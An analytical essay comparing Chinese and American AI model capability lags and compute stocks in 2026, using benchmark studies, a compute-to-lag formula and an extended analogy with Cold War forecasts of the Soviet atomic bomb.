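Chinese developers have kept their models close to American ones with far fewer chips by economising and copying. Their capability lag, the time their best model takes to match what the best American model could already do, was a matter of months in 2026. China's compute volume lag, its shortfall in total compute, was roughly sixfold. A forecaster who knows only one of these figures can easily misjudge the other.

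### Measuring the gap between models

Most estimates of the capability lag combine many benchmarks into one score with item response theory, a method that comes from school exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. This puts models on a single scale even if they were given different tests, and makes easy tasks count less than hard ones.

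Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long a better American model had been available. Up to the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

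Epoch AI found that open models, which have downloadable weights, were an average of four months behind closed models from January to May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. The gap was six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright.

In May 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, the odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, as for DeepSeek. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released in June. It matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one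 from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

Other tests of cybersecurity give similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months.

The most recent estimate of the lag is also one of the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew by 29 days because no better open model came out in that time.

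| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months; 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
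| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of the tasks were not public. On one of these, rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On public mathematics problems, both scored above 95 percent, so those tests could show little difference between them.

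Developers can train for public tests, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Old tests also become less useful as models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore scores models relative to the best result of their era. On that scale, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 40 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76, while DeepSeek-V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

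The estimated lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, depends on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but about five months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. In advanced mathematics, it was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

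Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded from Kimi K3's scores that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 well below the latest American models in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain such uneven results, because a model trained on another's answers improves mainly in the subjects those answers cover.

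The same thing happened with K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the index Raschka used, which the same firm designed for comparisons over time, it was level with Fable 5.1.

The measured lag also depends on how ties are treated. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in April, and a Chinese model scores 100 in June. China is five months behind by Raschka's rule, which counts from January, when an American model first scored 100. It is two months behind by Epoch AI's rule, which counts from April, when the best American score rose above 100.

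Open models and Chinese models are also distinct groups. Between January 2023 and October 2025 open models were three months behind on average, compared with seven months for Chinese models over almost the same period. Part of the difference is that Meta, an American company, was releasing strong open models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind at release. By December 2026 Chinese open models had overtaken American ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as China's Kimi.

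All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they leave out unreleased American models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, until 9 June. Measuring from the date of internal use would widen the gap by at most three and a half months, because Chinese companies also use their models internally before release. However, scaling01 thinks Chinese companies spend less time on safety tests.

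A lag measured backwards also can't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In July scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release. China may have matched it sooner. By Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in autumn 2026, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview.

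The evidence for 2026 supports a lag of about three months on tasks that developers commonly train for, and six to eight months on less familiar ones.

### Counting China's compute

Two writers at ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total compute in the spring of 2026. One counted about 460,000 H100 equivalents bought legally from foreign companies and 904,000 made by Chinese companies, then added smuggled and rented chips for a total of 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 20 million, so China had about 14 percent of it and the rest of the world had about six times as much as China. Over ChinaTalk's range, the rest of the world had between 3 and 10 times as much.

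The other writer at ChinaTalk started from what Chinese AI is used for. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100e running constantly. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so these uses need 431,000 H100e installed. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of 558,000 (after rounding). The writer assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, being installed or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e acquired.

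This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 20 percent is a guess. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The calculation mainly shows that a total in the low millions is plausible.

A ChinaTalk reader suggested checking the site's estimate against a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision. If the official was counting at that precision, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million excluding rented chips.

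### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who helped produce the CNAS estimate of smuggling, forecast that in 2026 China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this is about 800,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 375,000 to 1.5 million. The forecast excludes rented chips.

| Source of chips | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence |
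|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | 480,000 | No public total; orders still unconfirmed in the spring, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | About 880,000, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 120,000 | Perhaps 620,000 smuggled, by a rough conversion from trade data |

If the later figures are right, China acquired about 1.5 million H100e even without any H200s. That is nearly twice Grunewald's central forecast and at the top of his range. He had included every important source of chips, but gave the most weight to legal imports, which two governments and a company could each stop. He also expected the memory shortage to hold Huawei back more than it did.

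### Turning a compute ratio into years

A large difference in compute can correspond to a short delay because the compute behind leading models grows so fast. Suppose the leader has r times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) as the follower, and the follower's grows g-fold each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when gᵗ = r, so

t = ln r / ln g.

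A common value for g is 12, which assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. At that rate, a tenfold deficit means a lag of about 0.9 years, and a 25-fold deficit about 1.3 years. More recent estimates suggest a higher value. Multiplying McGuire's 4.2-fold growth in compute by a fourfold gain in efficiency, in line with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives about 17.

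| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag for a 6-fold deficit | 10-fold | 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold (compute grows but methods don't improve) | 15 months | 19 months | 27 months |
| 8-fold (compute doubles, efficiency quadruples) | 10 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 12-fold | 9 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 17-fold | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months |

The sixfold deficit is ChinaTalk's central estimate for China's total compute, and the 25-fold deficit is about the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in 2026. An analyst who counts only Huawei's chips would therefore expect a lag nearly twice as long as an analyst who counts all the compute China can use.

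The most important assumption is that both sides have equally good algorithms. At 17-fold growth, each doubling of the deficit adds about three months. The lag would therefore be about three months longer if American companies had secret methods that made them twice as efficient, and about three months shorter if distillation halved the compute Chinese companies need. Without improvement in methods, as in the table's top row, lags would be about twice as long.

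The formula also assumes that effective compute grows at the same rate on both sides, since otherwise the deficit would change every year, and that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model. The second assumption is doubtful, because a company with many customers needs most of its chips to serve them. The ratio of total compute can therefore differ greatly from the ratio of compute used to train their best models.

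Individual models allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The ratio is about 16, which implies a lag of almost 12 months at 17-fold annual growth. Kimi K2 Thinking's score was about seven months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but a capability lag shorter than the compute lag is consistent with a follower that benefits from copying.

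Compute is an even worse guide to differences in capability between individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with more than 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 was released four months earlier and scored only two points higher on the ECI.

### What volume decides

A company needs only one good training run to have a strong model, but it needs chips for every copy it runs. Ordinary chatbot use takes few chips. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. The number would be about 16,000 at the rate ChinaTalk uses for business customers, 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e. Either figure is under 1 percent of China's total.

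Agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, need far more compute than casual users. An agent that processes 100,000 tokens an hour around the clock uses as many tokens as 2,400 of those users, and one H100e can run eight such agents. If China gave a tenth of its 2.8 million H100e to agents, it could run about 2.2 million at once. A country with six times the compute could give the same share to agents and run more than 13 million equally capable agents.

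Chinese demand for compute may already exceed supply. ChinaTalk calculated that if use grew fivefold during 2026, as it has worldwide, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year. The Institute for Progress expected it to have 4.6 million. Companies can respond by serving smaller models, raising prices or turning customers away, as Moonshot did in July. These responses cost them revenue that could have paid for more chips. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability.

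Developers also use compute for research. ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese experiments outside the main training runs use about 50 million H100e-hours a year, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training about 18 times. A developer with six times as much compute can test six times as many ideas, or test each one at a larger scale.

If AI agents take over much of this research, a difference in compute volume could become a growing difference in capability. Suppose automated research lets the leader improve its efficiency eightfold a year while the follower still manages fourfold. The deficit then doubles every year, and the lag grows by about three months each year. This would happen only if the leader kept its discoveries to itself. Followers can also automate research, and Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level chip software that makes experiments run faster.

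Compute volume hardly matters for some dangers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A government worried about that ability should watch the capability lag, but it should watch compute volume if its concern is which country can run more AI agents.

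### How large would the gap be without the controls?

Chinese developers' dependence on foreign chips supports the view that the controls explain the lag. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. They expected the equipment controls and weaker Chinese chip software to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. The formula also supports the link between compute and capability, since at 17-fold growth a sixfold deficit implies about the lag that Epoch AI measured.

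However, the gap narrowed from 14 months in May 2024 to between 3 and 8 months in 2026, while the United States tightened its controls by restricting high-bandwidth memory and the H20. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead, given their developers' advantage in compute. He also thinks closed models tend to be more useful than open ones with similar scores, so the real gap may have narrowed less.

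Companies that can buy any chip have also fallen behind. Amazon's Ergo trailed the best closed models by six months, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored below K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. Europe faces no comparable restrictions and has had no model at the frontier since 2023. Plentiful chips therefore don't guarantee a leading model. Moonshot and DeepSeek could still have gained a lot from more chips, because they have already proved that they can use them well.

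Epoch AI's index also has no earlier period for comparison, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the first broad controls. Distillation makes the controls' effect harder still to judge, because a company that trains on the outputs of American models may stay a few months behind them however many chips it has. ChinaTalk writes that without a reliable count of China's compute, judgements about the controls rest on "hunches".

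The formula can at least suggest how large the effect is. Suppose that without the controls China would have had 25 percent of the world's compute instead of 14, in line with its former share of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the world would then have had three times China's compute instead of six times, and at 17-fold growth the lag would have been about three months shorter. If algorithms did not improve, the lag would have been about six months shorter.

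This estimate could be too high, since Chinese companies have much less money to spend than American ones and might not have bought that much compute. It could be too low if a lack of the newest chips for large training runs held them back, since a national total doesn't show that shortage. An effect of a few months seems more likely than none or several years. The effect on volume is larger. On the same assumption, China would have had 5 million H100e in spring 2026 instead of 2.8 million.

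The November 2026 rule on remote access will be a better test because it removes compute suddenly. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, losing all rented chips would cut China's total compute in 2026 by about a fifth, and the formula implies that this would add only about one month to the lag. If Chinese models fall much further behind in 2027 than the formula implies, the newest chips matter more than total compute.

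## How uranium and chips differ as things to deny

American analysts could not have estimated the date of the first Soviet bomb by converting a ratio into months in this way. The Soviet Union needed 196 tonnes of uranium for its first two reactors, regardless of how much the United States had. A fiftyfold American lead in plutonium did not delay the Soviet test. By the end of 1949 American reactors had made about 950 kilograms and the Soviet Union had 19, by Chernyshev's figures.

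With chips, the leader's own output creates much of the gap. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If American companies triple their compute in a year in which Chinese companies double theirs, the ratio between them grows by half with or without export controls, so a growing ratio is poor evidence that the controls are working.

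The leader's growth also raises how much compute a rival needs to keep up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But a rival that wants one particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, is in a better position than the Soviet Union was, because the compute it needs falls every year as methods improve, while the production reactor always needed 150 tonnes of uranium.

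The leaders may not be able to keep increasing their compute so fast. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent of the total, and after that they could grow little faster than it does. If the compute needed for the largest training run then tripled each year instead of growing 4.2 times, a rival could keep up for longer. The rival in the earlier calculation, which had ten times the compute it needed and doubled its compute every year, could match that run for almost six years instead of three. Denial would therefore become less effective even if the controls stayed the same.

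### Finding ore and building machines

Uranium proved plentiful once governments searched for it. Chernyshev reports that the Soviet Union and its allies found and opened more than 50 deposits, with reserves of 84,000 tonnes. By 1949 the Soviet Union had accumulated only a quarter as much uranium as the United States, but its supply that year was already 86 percent of the American supply. Ord concludes that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control the world's uranium in the long run.

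Ord's diagram of what a bomb requires separates steps that are all necessary from alternatives, any one of which is enough. The search for ore consists mostly of alternatives. Most of the 320 Soviet geological parties could have failed without stopping the project, as long as a few succeeded. In a lithography machine, by contrast, nearly every part has to work. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* explains that each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 components and that the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. China is weak even in some of the materials. Its companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings for two older kinds of lithography.

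Much of the necessary skill has also never been written down. Members of China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The prototype also contains parts from old ASML machines. China is using foreign experts and parts much as the Soviet Union used German metallurgists and uranium. But the German uranium provided much of the fuel for two reactors, while salvaged parts cannot equip a whole industry.

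AI Futures Project forecasts that Chinese immersion machines, the older type, that can make 7-nanometre chips will be in large-scale use between 2032 and 2038, and Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. The ranges come from two methods, both based on how long the same work took ASML and its customers. One adds that time to the date when China began. The other matches China's prototypes to ASML's early machines and adds the years that ASML still needed.

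A determined government might beat these dates. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, a step China can skip, and for many of the years counted, no chipmaker was ready to make 7-nanometre chips. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's had. Even if China needs only half as long as ASML did from a similar prototype, it won't have EUV machines in commercial use until after 2030.

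A stock of chips also loses value faster than a stock of uranium. Uranium oxide doesn't spoil, so the oxide found in the tannery at Neustadt-Glewe was as useful as newly mined oxide. Newer chips soon surpass old ones. By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 more than half. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, a stock equal to 10 percent of the total would be about 1 percent two years later.

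### Bombs had to be counted too

Once a country had built its first bomb, more uranium let it build more bombs. American forecasters also underestimated how many the Soviet Union would build. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it completed the first in 1953, or 50 if it did so in 1950.

In CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who compile estimates of nuclear arsenals, later put the Soviet stockpile in 1955 at 200. The American figures below are official counts released by the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1993. The second column gives the CIA's revised mid-year forecasts, from the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*, a 1950 review of American strategy.

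| Year | CIA forecast after the 1949 test | Later estimate of Soviet bombs | American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | none | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 10 to 20 | 5 | 299 |
| 1951 | 25 to 40 | 25 | 438 |
| 1952 | 45 to 90 | 50 | 841 |
| 1953 | 70 to 135 | 120 | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 | 1,703 |
| 1955 | none | 200 | 2,422 |

The early date of the Soviet test explains little of the error in the 1948 forecast. Both CIA maximums imply about ten bombs a year, so a first bomb in August 1949 would have raised the maximum for 1955 to only about 60. The later estimate is more than three times that. It may be inaccurate, since the same table puts the American stockpile in 1955 about a quarter above the official count. But even if the Soviet figure is 50 percent too high, the true number would be about 133.

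The belief that uranium was scarce may have distorted forecasts of how many bombs the Soviet Union would have more than forecasts of when it would get its first, since only the number changed when the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet reserves. The Soviet Union also found a way to use less uranium per bomb. In 1951 it tested a bomb containing enriched uranium, and Chernyshev credits this design with increasing the arsenal severalfold.

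The National Security Council's *NSC 68* judged that American bombs were probably enough to deter a direct Soviet attack for the moment, but that the danger would come when the Soviet Union had enough bombs for a decisive surprise attack. An extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”* calls the date of the 200th Soviet bomb critical, because planners assumed that about half would hit their targets and that 100 hits would seriously damage the United States. At ten bombs a year, the Soviet Union would have built its 200th around 1970.

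In 1955 the United States still had 12 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. It had passed 200, about the Soviet total in 1955, between 1949 and 1950. The Soviet Union was therefore five to six years behind in the number of bombs, though its first test had come only four years after the American one. The count also leaves out explosive power, which in the American stockpile rose from 4 megatons in 1949 to 2,880 in 1955.

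### What "years behind" means

Gordin attributes the bad forecasts partly to what he calls the problem of specification. Depending on the forecaster, having the bomb could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a bomb, building a large stockpile or being able to strike American cities. Forecasters could therefore agree on "five years" while predicting different events. They could also repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the predicted date had moved.

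How long the Soviet Union took depends heavily on which event is counted. Starting from September 1945, it had its first reactor running in fifteen months and tested a bomb in four years. It had about 50 bombs after seven years and 200 after ten. That September, Groves forecast seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. This was much too long for a test but would have been about right for a stockpile of 50 to 200 bombs, though he doesn't seem to have meant a stockpile.

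Forecasts about China have the same problem. *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology* (Lim, 2024) reported that ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, put the gap at ten years in July 2024. By December he was saying 10 to 15 years. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* also gives that range as the best case for how long China would need to build its own EUV machines and supply chain. That is a different measure, because a country ten years behind could need more or less than ten years to catch up.

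| What the claim measures | How far behind China is |
|---|---|
| Ability of the best AI models | about 3 to 8 months |
| First 7-nanometre chips (TSMC in 2018, SMIC in 2022) | 4 years |
| Huawei's planned 970 chip, compared with Nvidia's B200 | about 4 years, if Huawei keeps to its schedule |
| Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips with home-made immersion machines | 14 to 20 years, by AI Futures Project's dates |
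| Large-scale production with home-made EUV machines | 17 to 24 years, by the same forecast |

The last two rows compare China's forecast dates with TSMC's first commercial production on ASML machines, in 2018 and 2020. All five rows could be correct. A reader who takes the last row to be about AI models will be wrong by a factor of at least 25.

### Checks on a denial estimate

An estimator should start by adding up every way the rival can obtain the input. According to Chernyshev, about 73 percent of the natural uranium the Soviet Union had by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia, so counting only Soviet mines would have underestimated the total by a factor of almost four. The total should include hidden sources even if their size has to be guessed, because leaving them out assumes they are zero. Epoch AI's assumption that investigators detect a quarter of chip smuggling is one such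 guess.

Forecasters also benefit from repeating the calculation for a rival that doesn't care about cost, the case Groves named and dismissed. Ignoring cost will make some steps much faster but hardly change others. Gordin observes that physics was the only part of the Soviet project that state terror could not speed up. China's main national chip fund plans to invest $48 billion in its current phase, partly in lithography. That money can pay suppliers that have no commercial reason to do the work, but it can't replace years of trial production. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's work better, so a forecaster has to judge whether the government will force them to use domestic ones and accept the losses.

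When evidence of what a rival is producing conflicts with an estimate of its supplies, analysts should usually revise the estimate. The analysts who studied the Bitterfeld calcium instead kept their estimate and discounted the evidence. A finished product is better evidence than an order for materials, but it can still have more than one explanation. A strong Chinese model may mean that its developer has more chips than outsiders thought, or that it needed fewer. Analysts should then revise their estimates of both the chips it has and the chips it needed, unless other evidence, such as customs records, shows which estimate was wrong.

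A range helps only if it allows for error in the assumption most likely to be wrong. The CIA's maximums of 20 and 50 bombs differed only in the date of the first bomb and used the same slow rate of production. Even a very wide range can fail if it starts too late. In 1948 Compton told a reporter that a Soviet bomb was at least four years away and that he wouldn't be surprised if it came after 1970. The Soviets tested their first bomb the next year.

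Finally, the estimator should say in advance what observation would prove the estimate wrong. SemiAnalysis's forecast of Huawei's output for 2026 was badly wrong, but it gave a number, a year and its assumptions, so readers could see which sources of memory it had missed. AI Futures Project defines its milestones by large-scale commercial production, so a working prototype would not count. Its forecast would be wrong if a Chinese factory were making 7-nanometre chips in large numbers on Chinese immersion machines by 2029.

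### What one surprise proves

Forecasters can also make the opposite error and treat a single surprise as proof that denial never works. The Soviet test showed that the CIA's most probable date was wrong, but the uranium shortage may still have delayed the Soviet project. The original Soviet plan of 1945 called for a test in 1947, two years before the actual test. Chernyshev argues that even an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have helped, because the country had no uranium to work with. The delay had other causes too, so its length doesn't show how much the shortage slowed the project.

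After the test, the Soviet Union still had material for only a few bombs. Its 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949 were enough for three cores like the one in the Nagasaki bomb. The CIA, which had just underestimated the Soviet project, now expected it to produce 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, at least twice the later estimate for that year.

It would be a similar mistake to read too much into DeepSeek's success in January 2025. One strong, cheap model was little evidence of how many customers Chinese companies could serve or whether China could make its own advanced chips. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept such machines out since. Seven years later, China has a prototype EUV machine but none in commercial production.
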